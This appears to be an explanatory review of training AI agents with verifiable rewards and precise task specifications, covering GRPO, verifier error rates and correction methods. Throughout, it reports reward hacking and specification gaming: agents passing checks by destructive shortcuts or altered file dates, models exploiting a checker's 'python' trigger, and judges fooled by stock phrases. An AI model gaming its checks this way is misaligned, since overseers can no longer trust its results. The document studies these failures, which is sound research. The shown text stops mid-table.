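# Checkable feedback and concise task specifications as a basis for safe AI agents

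## What are checkable signals and task specifications, and why would they make an agent safe?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, reading the results and acting again. The tools might include a command line, a web browser or a company's booking system, and a call to any of them can change something outside the conversation. A misunderstanding can therefore do more harm than it would with a chatbot, whose bad answers a user can ignore. For example, an agent might delete a file that can't be recovered.

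During training, developers steer an agent by scoring its work and adjusting the model towards whatever scored well. Feedback is a *checkable signal* when a verifier (a program, model or person that judges whether work is acceptable) can produce it from evidence, such as a test result or the final state of a file system. Once the agent is in use, people steer it by writing a *task specification*, which states the goal, the context needed to reach it and the constraints on how the agent may reach it.

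### The agent loop

A run is easiest to picture as a growing record. It opens with the task. The model reads the record and proposes an action, say a shell command. The software around the model executes the command and appends the output, the model reads the longer record, and the cycle repeats until the model gives a final response or runs out of time. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), a paper on coding agents, writes such a run as

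$$\tau = (q, a_1, o_1, \dots, a_T, o_T)$$

where $q$ is the initial task context, $a_t$ is the action at step $t$ and $o_t$ is the observation that comes back. A score $R(\tau)$, 1 if the run resolved the task and 0 if it did not, covers the whole sequence. This makes learning hard, because the policy (the model being trained, seen as a rule that maps situations to actions) has to commit to one action at a time while the score arrives only at the end.

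The *harness* is the software that supplies the model's context, runs its tool calls and records what it does. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes an agent as a configured system made up of the model, the harness, the environment it acts on, and the user or institution that delegates authority to it. A better set of commands in the harness can change how often the same model succeeds, so results attributed to the model often depend on the harness too.

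Training feedback changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any text, so it affects every later task. An instruction changes only what the model reads during one run.

### One task and two checks

In a hypothetical task, an agent must delete the log files older than 30 days from one directory, change nothing else, and report how many it deleted.

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how agents cope with incomplete instructions, divides a specification into goal, context and constraints. The goal is the intended final state and deliverable, which in the log-file task are no old log files and a correct count. The context is what the agent needs to know to get there, such as which directory is meant, which files count as logs, and whether age is measured from a file's creation or its last edit. "Change nothing else" is a constraint, of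 the kind the paper calls a preservation requirement.

Suppose the directory holds twelve old logs, five newer ones and a settings file. Before the agent starts, a script records every file along with a fingerprint of its contents. After the agent finishes, two checks can run. The first passes if all twelve old logs are gone and the agent reported twelve. The second passes if every other file is still there with the same fingerprint.

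Suppose an agent counts the old logs, empties the whole directory with a single command, and reports twelve. It passes the first check but fails the second, because it has also destroyed five current logs and the settings file. Huang and colleagues score the two separately, a distinction worth keeping throughout. *Completion* means that the agent did the task, *compliance* means that it kept the constraints, and *success* requires both.

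| What the agent does | Completion | Compliance | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the twelve old logs and reports twelve | yes | yes | yes |
| Empties the directory and reports twelve | yes | no | no |
| Deletes nothing and asks which directory is meant | no | yes | no |
| Deletes the five newer logs by mistake | no | no | no |

An agent that does nothing is perfectly compliant, which is one reason not to measure safety by compliance alone. Stopping to ask can still be the right choice, even though it leaves the task unfinished.

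Both checks here are *outcome checks*, which test the final result. They can't detect violations that leave no trace in that result. For example, every fingerprint would still match if the agent had read a password file along the way. In one of Huang and colleagues' tasks, which concerns directory permissions, the agent fails compliance if it opens a prohibited credential source, even when the final permissions are correct. Detecting this requires the log of the agent's actions. A check on an individual action or intermediate product is a *step check*.

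Neither check relies on the agent's own account. Zhu and Cai use "verifiable" to mean that evidence outside that account can establish whether the model succeeded, whether it followed the rules and whether it caused important side effects. For example, the file listing is evidence for or against the agent's claim of twelve deletions.

### How a check becomes training

Developers can use a check to accept or reject one piece of work, or they can run it thousands of times and train a model on the results. *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly documented recipe for training language models, introduced the name *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) for this kind of training. Earlier practice used a reward model, a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer. RLVR replaces the reward model with a verification function. In *Tulu 3*, the model being trained received a fixed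 reward if the function found its answer correct and zero otherwise, over roughly 30,000 prompts in mathematics and exact instruction-following.

For the log-file task, one round of training would go like this:

1. The policy attempts the task several times from the same starting state. Its choices involve some randomness, so the attempts differ.
2. The verifier scores each attempt 0 or 1.
3. The training program compares each score with the average of the group.
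4. It adjusts the weights so that attempts above the average become more likely and attempts below it less likely.

The comparison in the third step is the core of *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) proposed for training on mathematics problems. The older algorithm used in *Tulu 3*, called PPO, needs an additional network to estimate how good an attempt should be expected to be. GRPO does without that network and uses the group's own average as the baseline. For a group of $G$ attempts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of attempt $i$ is

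$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

If the policy makes eight attempts and two pass, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The standard deviation, which measures the spread of the rewards, is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each passing attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failing attempt gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero. If only one attempt had passed, its advantage would have been +2.65, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one.

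In the original method, every token (a word or piece of a word) in an attempt receives that attempt's advantage. For agents, the unit is a whole run of perhaps 10 to 100 steps, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). The training program skips text returned by tools, since the model did not write it. Groups are typically small, four to eight runs, because each run takes a lot of compute. But *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) trained an agent on sixteen attempts per task and subtracted the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, which would give +0.75 and −0.25 in the example above.

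When all eight attempts get the same score, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the policy learns nothing from the task. *SETA* (2026), which trained agents to work in a command line, dropped such groups and gave partial credit for the fraction of tests passed. Partial credit raised the share of tasks with useful variation in reward from 49% to 86%. But in something like the log-file task, an agent that empties the directory would get half the credit for passing one of the two checks.

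### Where a check can be wrong

Suppose the developer had written only the first check, and that of the two passing attempts in the earlier group of eight, one removed the twelve old logs and the other emptied the directory. Both would get +1.73, because the calculation distinguishes attempts only by their check results, and training would make both kinds of behaviour more likely. With the second check added, the careful attempt gets +2.65 and the destructive one gets −0.38, the same as the other failures.

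The emptied directory was a *false positive*: the verifier accepted work that was wrong. A *false negative* is the reverse, a verifier rejecting work that was right. The log-file task can produce those too. If the server writes a line to today's log while the agent is working, that file's fingerprint changes, and a strict version of the second check will fail an agent that did everything properly. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, define the two error rates as conditional probabilities:

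$$\rho^+ = P(\text{accept} \mid \text{wrong}), \qquad \rho^- = P(\text{reject} \mid \text{right})$$

A verifier with a $\rho^+$ of 5% passes one in twenty wrong attempts, but if nearly all attempts are wrong, most of the attempts it passes may still be wrong. Under simple assumptions, J, the rate of accepting right work minus the rate of accepting wrong work, determines how strongly the signal drives learning. Gupta and Joshi also point out that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives.

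A developer could remove many of these errors. For example, the second check could ignore lines that the server itself appended. But "right" and "wrong" in these definitions refer to what the person wanted, and a program has access only to files, outputs and logs. The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) states that every verifier is a proxy for human intent and "never the intent itself".

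To build coding tasks, the Qwen Team take a real bug fix from a public code repository and require the verifier to fail on the code before the fix and pass on the code after it. The equivalent for log files would be to run the checks on the untouched directory and then on one that a person had cleaned by hand. This catches a broken check but establishes very little about the thousands of other states in which an agent might leave the directory. The Qwen Team also say that their procedure does not guarantee that the tests match the instruction.

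### The case for checks and precise tasks

The strongest form of the thesis combines precise specifications with reliable checks. A precise specification leaves the agent less to guess. If the task names one directory, the agent cannot confuse it with another. An instruction to "change nothing else" rules out editing the settings file or any other file on the machine, so the specification doesn't have to list every hazard. Mistakes will remain, but a reliable check makes them rarer when used in training, and after deployment it can stop a bad result before anybody relies on it. Neither the specification nor the check requires the developer to understand what goes on inside the model.

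The task specification and the checks also have to match. *SETA* required every test to assess a goal stated in the instructions, and removed tests that enforced unstated conventions. Otherwise, training would penalize an agent for missing a requirement it had no way to know. I think the opposite gap is more dangerous, because an agent in the group of eight earns nothing for keeping a constraint that appears in the instructions but in no check.

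Evidence from program verification supports the thesis. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) trained a model against a program verifier, software that tries to prove mathematically that code meets a formal specification. The model's success rate on unseen problems from DafnyBench, a set of such tasks, rose from 66.1% to 93.5%. It also improved on three collections of problems it had never trained on, one of them in an unfamiliar proof language. This is about as favourable a setting as exists, because the specification is exact and the checker is built on logic, but training still included an integrity audit that could overrule the verifier.

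Huang and colleagues ran five models in four harnesses on 48 tasks. When the specification was complete, the agents followed the constraints in 98.7% of runs and completed the task in 77.0%. When the specification left out the relevant restrictions, compliance fell to 4.7%. Even with a complete specification, agents broke constraints in 1.3% of runs, which is not negligible for an agent that runs thousands of times a day and can delete things.

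### The main doubt

Long before language-model agents, people working in requirements engineering, the part of software engineering that works out what a system should do, knew that a program can meet its specification and still fail its purpose. In 1997, Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson set out a framework that separated what people want to be true in the world, what the software must do, and the knowledge of the world that connects the two. Machine learning later supplied examples of the problem. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit the same three targets, and it scored on average 20% more than human players without finishing the race. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced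 small test environments for several safety problems, including avoiding side effects, which corresponds to "change nothing else" in the log-file task. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) collected around 60 examples of agents that satisfied the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one, but it flipped the red block over instead because its reward depended on the height of that block's bottom face.

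Krakovna and colleagues concluded that a weak learning algorithm may miss a loophole in the specification and do roughly what the designer meant, while a stronger one finds it. A slightly faulty specification can therefore work well for years and then fail because the agent got better.

The Qwen Team make the corresponding argument about today's coding agents. They write that as training continues, the policy learns both to satisfy the check and to exploit cases where passing it doesn't achieve what was intended. They call this *reward hacking* and regard it as inevitable under sustained optimization against an imperfect objective, so that no fixed reward function stays effective as the policy improves. "Inevitable" is probably too strong for any particular check, because training can only reinforce behaviour that turns up among the attempts, and a false positive that the policy never produces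 has no effect on it. Gupta and Joshi call a false positive *exploitable* only if the policy can produce it often enough to learn it. More false positives can become exploitable as the policy becomes more capable.

The other doubt is about the specification, and better checks would not resolve it. Suppose one of the twelve old logs is evidence in a legal dispute and the company has to keep it, but the user has forgotten this or never knew. The agent deletes twelve files, reports twelve and changes nothing else. Both checks pass, and both have worked as written. The Qwen Team observe that people often cannot state their full expectations until a counterexample exposes an omission, and here that happens only after the file is gone. A longer specification could have mentioned legal holds, but only if someone had thought to include them.

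## What does an agent learn from a check that makes mistakes?

A developer can rarely remove every error from a check, so it matters which errors training can tolerate. Random errors mostly slow learning. Errors reliably triggered by a particular kind of output are more dangerous, because training can teach the policy to produce that output instead of doing the task.

### How errors shrink the signal

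Take a verifier that accepts 10% of wrong attempts and rejects 20% of right ones, and assume that correctness is the only thing that affects its chance of a mistake. A right attempt then earns an average reward of 0.8 and a wrong attempt 0.1. A perfect verifier would put a gap of 1 between them, and this one leaves a gap of 0.7. In symbols,

$$J = E[r \mid \text{right}] - E[r \mid \text{wrong}] = (1 - \rho^-) - \rho^+ = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

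Statisticians call this quantity Youden's index.

If training subtracts the group's average reward, the verifier's errors scale the signal by exactly J. In a group of eight attempts with two right ones, the expected rewards add up to 2 × 0.8 + 6 × 0.1 = 2.2, or 0.275 per attempt. A right attempt stands 0.525 above this average and a wrong one 0.175 below it. With a perfect verifier the figures would be 0.75 and 0.25, so both have shrunk to 70% of their size. The original GRPO also divides by σ, the standard deviation of the noisy rewards, which makes the gap between right and wrong attempts J/σ. Here the errors raise σ from 0.433 to about 0.447, so the signal keeps 68% of its strength instead of 70%.

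A policy can learn even when most of the attempts that pass are wrong. If one attempt in a hundred is right, this verifier will accept, on average, 0.8 right attempts and 9.9 wrong ones out of every hundred. But a right attempt is still eight times as likely to be rewarded as a wrong one. As long as the verifier's errors are random, it is no more likely to reward one kind of wrong attempt than another.

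### Above, at and below zero

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this does over a whole training run. In their simplest model, an attempt is either right or wrong, and the probability $p$ that it is wrong changes at the rate

$$\dot{p} = -\eta \, \frac{J}{\sigma(p)} \, p^2 (1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Every factor on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. Above zero, wrong attempts die out. At zero, the verifier is no better than a coin toss and the policy drifts without improving. Below zero, wrong work earns more than right work, and training makes the policy worse until it fails every time.

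The size of J then affects only the speed of learning. A verifier with a J of 0.5 needs about twice as many training steps as a perfect one but should reach the same result, which the paper calls "rate, not fate". The exception is a policy that never gets a task right, because at $p = 1$ the right-hand side is zero for any verifier.

To test this, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on about 10,000 Python problems and flipped the test suite's pass/fail results at chosen rates. They ran each setting five times and measured how many of 594 held-out problems the model solved on its first attempt. Before this training, the model solved 12.8%.

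| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

The direction of learning changed where the theory predicted. Part of the drop in the last row may have occurred because the training software scored overlong answers as zero, which would push the real J even lower. The runs stopped after 1,410 steps, so they can't show that the noisy ones would eventually have caught up.

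False positives cost more than false negatives at the same J of 0.3. Rad and colleagues write that their theory of convergence supports this, but late in training it predicts the reverse: the share of wrong attempts should fall as $1/t^2$ when there are no false negatives, and only as $1/t$ when there are some. Their equation does fit the result early in training. Suppose a policy is wrong 87% of the time. A verifier that never accepts wrong work and misses 70% of right work gives very few rewards, so σ is only about 0.19 and J/σ is 1.55. If the verifier instead accepts all right work and 70% of wrong work, rewards are common, σ is about 0.44 and J/σ is 0.68. The two signals become equally strong when half the attempts are right, and past that point false positives are the cheaper error. None of the trained models came close to half. (These figures assume large groups. With eight attempts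 per group the early gap is smaller, though it has the same sign.)

Models in other experiments also tolerated many random errors, but less consistently than J suggests. Gupta and Joshi describe work by Lv and colleagues (2025), who flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, which leaves a J of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were flipped, although a J of 0.4 should at worst slow learning.

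The effect of noise also depends on the training set-up. Many developers add a *KL penalty*, which penalizes the policy for moving away from the starting model. In Rad and colleagues' equations, the policy then settles at a point that depends on J, so noise lowers the final accuracy and longer training doesn't recover it. Gupta and Joshi report that in experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues (2026), which combined this penalty with a fixed training length, random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model.

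### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

All of this assumes that errors don't depend on what the policy wrote. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error *random* if it depends only on whether the work is right, and *systematic* if it also depends on some property of the task or the output.

In the log-file task, a checking script that occasionally times out and fails a good run makes random errors. A script that misreads file names containing spaces makes systematic errors, because it fails every run on a directory with such names. The agent can't prevent these failures without breaking its instructions. A script that only looks for files dated more than 30 days ago allows an exploitable false positive, because an agent could pass by changing the dates on the old logs. Training would reinforce this whenever the agent tried it.

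Systematic errors that the policy can't trigger tend to do limited damage. For example, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reports that code tests that consistently accept certain wrong programs inflated the training reward, while accuracy on held-out problems stayed about the same.

To study exploitable errors in isolation, Egashira and colleagues trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can compute the exact answer, so they could build a chosen error into the checker and still track true accuracy. Qwen3-1.7B, which got 20.6% of the sums right before training, ended up as follows:

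| Checker used in training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| No errors | 85.6% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% |

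Each row is a separately trained model, so the fall from 85.6% to 0.6% compares the results of two runs. The "python" model still collapsed during its own run, finishing far below where it started. OLMo3, a 7-billion-parameter model from another family, ended at 2.0% with the same checker and 93.5% with a perfect one.

J can't explain this. The "python" checker never rejects a right answer, so its J can't be negative, and the theory for random errors would predict learning or, at worst, no progress. Suppose that in a group of eight attempts, two contain "python" and a wrong answer, one other is right, and the remaining five are wrong. The three rewarded attempts each have an advantage of +1.29, and two of them train the policy to write "python". Because all the undeserved rewards reinforce this same behavior, it becomes more frequent.

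Egashira and colleagues found that the model wrote Python-like code instead of just adding the word to its usual working. It couldn't run the code, so it made up the output. Once nearly every attempt did this, nearly every attempt passed, and training no longer favoured right answers over wrong ones. When the word was "Certainly", the model put it before its ordinary working, which was mostly correct, so accuracy rose for a while. Accuracy then stalled, again because almost every attempt passed.

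The difference lies in the company a trigger keeps. Egashira and colleagues measure it with the *conditional advantage* of a trigger $t$:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|} \sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i)$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of attempts that contain the trigger, and $A^*$ is the advantage that a perfect checker would have given. A positive value means that attempts containing the trigger are right more often than average. They repeated the experiment with dozens of three-word phrases, one training run for each, and four of these show how the outcome also depends on how common the phrase was at the start:

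| Accepted phrase | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

The policy never exploited "let me verify". Attempts containing the phrase were uncommon and tended to be wrong. Attempts without it could earn the reward by being right, so the phrase became rarer during training. Attempts containing "Reason step by" were wrong about as often but were twice as common, and the policy ended up repeating its prompt instead of answering.

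Other conditions can also keep a model from learning to exploit a checker's error. When the checker accepted "python" answers only half the time, the model no longer learned to give them. A small instruction-tuned model, one already trained to follow requests, never produced the word during training, so the faulty checker behaved like a perfect one.

A checker's error rate before training can therefore be a misleading guide to how good the trained model will be. In another test, one version of the checker accepted wrong answers slightly above or below the correct value, and another accepted them on only one side. The one-sided version made fewer errors at the start but produced worse models, probably because it pushed every answer in the same direction.

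Systematic false negatives did much less harm, because the policy can learn to avoid them. When a checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo padded its answers with repeated English words that fooled the language detector. After a delay, both models improved at arithmetic.

### Which way real checkers err

Programs that compare an answer with a reference mostly err by rejecting right answers. A strict comparison might treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different. Gupta and Joshi collect measurements in which such checkers were almost always correct when they accepted a mathematics answer, but they accepted only 86% to 93% of the right answers in mathematics and 35% to 58% on general science questions. In an audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct. Error rates also depend heavily on configuration. Four set-ups of widely used mathematics checkers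 accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of answers, all of which were mathematically equivalent to the reference.

Language models that judge answers tend to err in the other direction, by accepting wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi report that on MATH-500, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, for a J of about 0.90. A model judge rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, for a J of about 0.50. One reward model for mathematics, however, rejected 39.2% of right answers and accepted only 2.0% of wrong ones.

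A J of 0.5 would be tolerable if the errors were random, but often they aren't. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao and colleagues gave judges responses that contained no answer, only a single symbol or a stock opening phrase. Gupta and Joshi report average acceptance rates of 80.6% for Llama-3-70B, 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B and 14.6% for GPT-4o. Current judges may do better than these older ones, but larger judges were not reliably safer. In a training run against a susceptible judge, 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". In another experiment, five of ten runs collapsed, and most of the false positives were empty responses.

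Rule-based checkers can also accept wrong answers. One accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more. A policy can hardly exploit that error without nearly solving the problem, but if a model judge accepts empty responses, the policy can send one on every task.

### Rewards that carry no information

If J is zero, training should teach nothing. But Shao and colleagues reported in *Spurious Rewards* that random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Gupta and Joshi recount that Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse, and that most of Qwen's gain disappeared on a newer competition, AIME 2025.

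Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, a safeguard in GRPO that limits the ratio by which one update can change a token's probability. With a 20% limit, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping applies, while a token with probability 0.9 has no effective ceiling because a 20% increase would take it past 1. Random changes would otherwise cancel out, but clipping removes some of them, and on this account the rest strengthen what the model already tends to do. Qwen's mathematics models tend to reason in the style of code, which happens to help them. Rad and colleagues treat clipping as negligible when training steps are small, so their theory leaves this effect out.

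Contamination might also explain why meaningless rewards improve scores, since a model that had already seen the benchmark could be drawing on memorized answers. When Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Chen and colleagues also dispute the clipping explanation, because they calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to matter. They found gains outside the Qwen family as well, and they attribute the gains to the strength of the model.

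The studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings, and Gupta and Joshi regard the question as open. Contamination looks like the best explanation for the size of the MATH-500 gain, because it accounts for both the weak results on AIME 2025 and the difference between model families. It can't explain gains on material that a model has not seen. Rad and colleagues' run at J = 0 also amounted to training on random rewards, because the verifier accepted half of all solutions whether or not they were correct. That run also used a Qwen model, but on programming problems, and gained only 0.6 points. A rise on MATH-500 is therefore weak evidence that a reward was informative, unless the same model was also trained on random rewards for comparison.

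### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows how often the verifier errs, a formula can undo the average effect. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two. Their backward correction replaces the observed reward $\tilde{r}$ with

$$\hat{r} = \frac{\tilde{r} - \rho^+}{1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-}$$

With a false-positive rate of 0.1 and a false-negative rate of 0.2, an accepted attempt scores (1 − 0.1)/0.7 ≈ 1.29 and a rejected one scores (0 − 0.1)/0.7 ≈ −0.14. Right attempts, which pass 80% of the time, then average 1 and wrong ones average 0, as they would under a perfect verifier. The denominator, J, is small for a weak verifier, which makes the corrected rewards large and erratic. GRPO's usual normalization would cancel the correction, because it removes any shift or rescaling applied to every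 reward in a group, so Cai and colleagues skip it.

Their forward correction needs only the false-negative rate, $\rho^-$. It gives each accepted attempt a weight of $\rho^-$ and each rejected attempt a weight of $\rho^- - 1$. In the example, these weights are +0.2 and −0.8. The weights average zero over correct attempts and −0.7 over wrong ones, so training makes wrong attempts less likely and, on average, neither reinforces nor discourages correct ones.

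To estimate the false-negative rate during training, they send a random 10% of the answers that the rule-based checker rejects to TinyV, a small language model trained to catch wrongly rejected answers. Suppose the checker accepts 40 answers out of 100 and rejects 60. TinyV checks six of the rejected answers and overturns one. That suggests ten wrongly rejected answers in total, and a false-negative rate of 10/(40 + 10) = 20%.

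The table gives accuracy averaged over six mathematics benchmarks. "With appeals" means that answers rescued by TinyV counted as right, without any further correction.

| Model | Untrained | Rule-based checker | Model judge | Rule with appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
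| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The correction added 1.4 to 2.4 points over the plain checker. Appeals alone helped only one of the four models, perhaps because TinyV introduces false positives of its own. Gupta and Joshi cite gains of 2.6 to 2.8 points from the study that introduced TinyV, but note that it didn't report a false-positive rate. The judge did worse than the rule every time, and it left Llama below its starting point.

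The corrections helped more when Cai and colleagues injected heavier errors that depended on the format of the answer. Uncorrected training left Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B at 17.6, below the untrained model, while the two corrections brought it to 31.2 and 31.9. Noise also hurt performance outside the training task. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Llama-3.2-3B fell from 73.9% to 43.9% after uncorrected noisy training but kept its original score with either correction.

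Neither method has been tested against a false positive that a model can exploit, according to Gupta and Joshi. There is good reason to expect both to fail, since their formulas give every accepted attempt the same weight, whether it contains a right answer or the word "python". Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not hold when superficial features of an output affect the verdict. Gupta and Joshi also report that the forward correction failed when the reference answers were wrong in ways that matched the model's own mistakes, even when it was given the true error rates.

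Fixing exploitable errors requires better evidence about the work itself. Egashira and colleagues tried switching to the perfect checker at intervals. When they used it once every ten steps, most runs that would have plateaued were only delayed, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it every second step. Even then, the model usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct working, so it could presumably go back to exploiting the faulty checker.

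Another approach is to retrain the judge on the tricks that fool it. In an experiment Gupta and Joshi describe, retraining cut the average number of false positives in a training run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that had occurred without it. A new search still found inputs that fooled the retrained judges between 8.75% and 31% of the time.

### How far the evidence reaches

Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. The models rarely exceeded 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Several central results rest on a single training run or on one pairing of policy and judge. Qwen2.5-Math also appears to have had prior exposure to MATH-500, which makes results that depend on both less certain.

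The survey, which covers work up to September 2026, found no experiments that train agents on multi-step tasks and measure how the verifier's errors affect them. The distinction between random and exploitable errors should apply to agents too, because GRPO reinforces whatever passes regardless of the task. However, the error rates and the tolerances for them may differ. A model doing sums could influence its verifier only through the text of its answer. An agent can also change the files its verifier will inspect, for example by altering the dates on old logs, which probably gives it more ways to produce false positives.

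## Does checking intermediate steps help more than checking the result?

A check on each command could catch an agent that changes the dates on old logs to pass the final check. Step checks can also distinguish a careful run from a lucky one. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) points out that two runs can earn the same final score even though only one has recorded evidence for its intermediate results. For example, one agent might count the deleted files while another correctly guesses that there were twelve.

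Most researchers who train agents with step checks have the more practical aim of identifying which actions in a long run were good and keeping small errors from ruining the run.

### One score for many actions

Suppose an agent correctly deletes the twelve old logs but then reports deleting thirteen. The run fails. If two of the eight attempts in its group passed, GRPO gives every action in the failed run, including the correct deletions, an advantage of −0.58. *Credit assignment* is the problem of deciding which actions deserve credit or blame.

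With enough runs, the problem mostly disappears, because correct deletions turn up more often in runs that pass, where they get +1.73, so training reinforces them on average. But agent runs take a lot of compute, and the noise is large. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured this noise while training a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as heating an object. Among actions that several runs took in identical situations, more than 40% at the peak had a positive advantage in one run and a negative one in another. Between 39% and 47% of all runs completed at least one subgoal but failed the task, and received the same zero reward as runs that achieved nothing.

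After GRPO training, the model solved 76.7% of tasks that need at most four actions and 53.5% of those that need more than seven. This drop fits the diagnosis, although longer tasks would be harder under any training method.

### How errors add up

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 100 steps without an error in $0.99^{100} \approx 37\%$ of runs. If checks catch and repair nine in ten errors, the uncorrected error rate falls to 0.1% per step, and $0.999^{100} \approx 90\%$ of runs succeed.

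This calculation assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step, and that one uncorrected error ruins the run. Agents sometimes notice their own mistakes, which would make 37% too pessimistic. But one mistake can also lead to more. *Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes coding agents that form a wrong idea about a bug and choose which files to read next based on it, so that their later actions reinforce the idea.

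The 90% figure also depends on every repair working and on the checks never rejecting a good step. A check that rejects 1% of good steps would interrupt 63% of flawless 100-step runs at least once. Nobody can restore a deleted file that has no backup, so a check on the deletion is useful only if it runs before the command.

*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested how well coding agents build on their own earlier work. Each of its 69 tasks is a chain of 5 to 15 programming requests, and each request starts from the code the agent left after the previous one. Each request counts as one step and involves two to four hours of work, far more than a single tool call. Models often passed individual steps, but the best of the nine models tested, Claude Opus 5.5, completed the whole chain in only 18.5% of runs.

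Failures were concentrated in particular tasks. If every task had had an 18.5% chance of success, the model would have solved 56% of the tasks at least once in four attempts, but it solved 31.9%. A constant success rate of about 82% per step would produce the 18.5% figure for the average chain of 8.3 steps, but this calculation does not account for the differences between tasks.

### Scoring each action with a program

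Step scores can come from a program that tests an action or its effects, from a model trained to rate steps, or from running the policy several times from that step and counting the successes. When a suitable program exists, it gives the most dependable scores.

Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning*, turned puzzle-solving programs into step checks. One of their puzzles was Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Training works as follows:

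1. The policy proposes four moves from the current position.
2. A search program finds $D(s)$, the smallest number of moves that will solve the puzzle from position $s$.
3. A move scores +1 if it reduces $D$ by one, 0 if it is legal but does not, and −1 if it is illegal or unreadable.
4. The training program subtracts the average of the four scores and rescales the results across the batch.
5. The program plays one of the highest-scoring moves, and the cycle repeats from the new position.

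If the four moves score +1, +1, 0 and −1, subtracting their average of 0.25 gives +0.75, +0.75, −0.25 and −1.25 before rescaling. The policy learns from every position where the scores differ, even if it never finishes the puzzle.

In Minesweeper, the checker uses the visible board to calculate the probability that each square hides a mine, and it rewards the safest available move. That move earns +1 even if it hits a mine. An outcome reward would penalize it, but even the best possible player sometimes has to guess, and the checker's own strategy won only 78.6% of games.

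Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B separately on each puzzle and measured the percentage it solved:

| Training | Sokoban | Sudoku | Minesweeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
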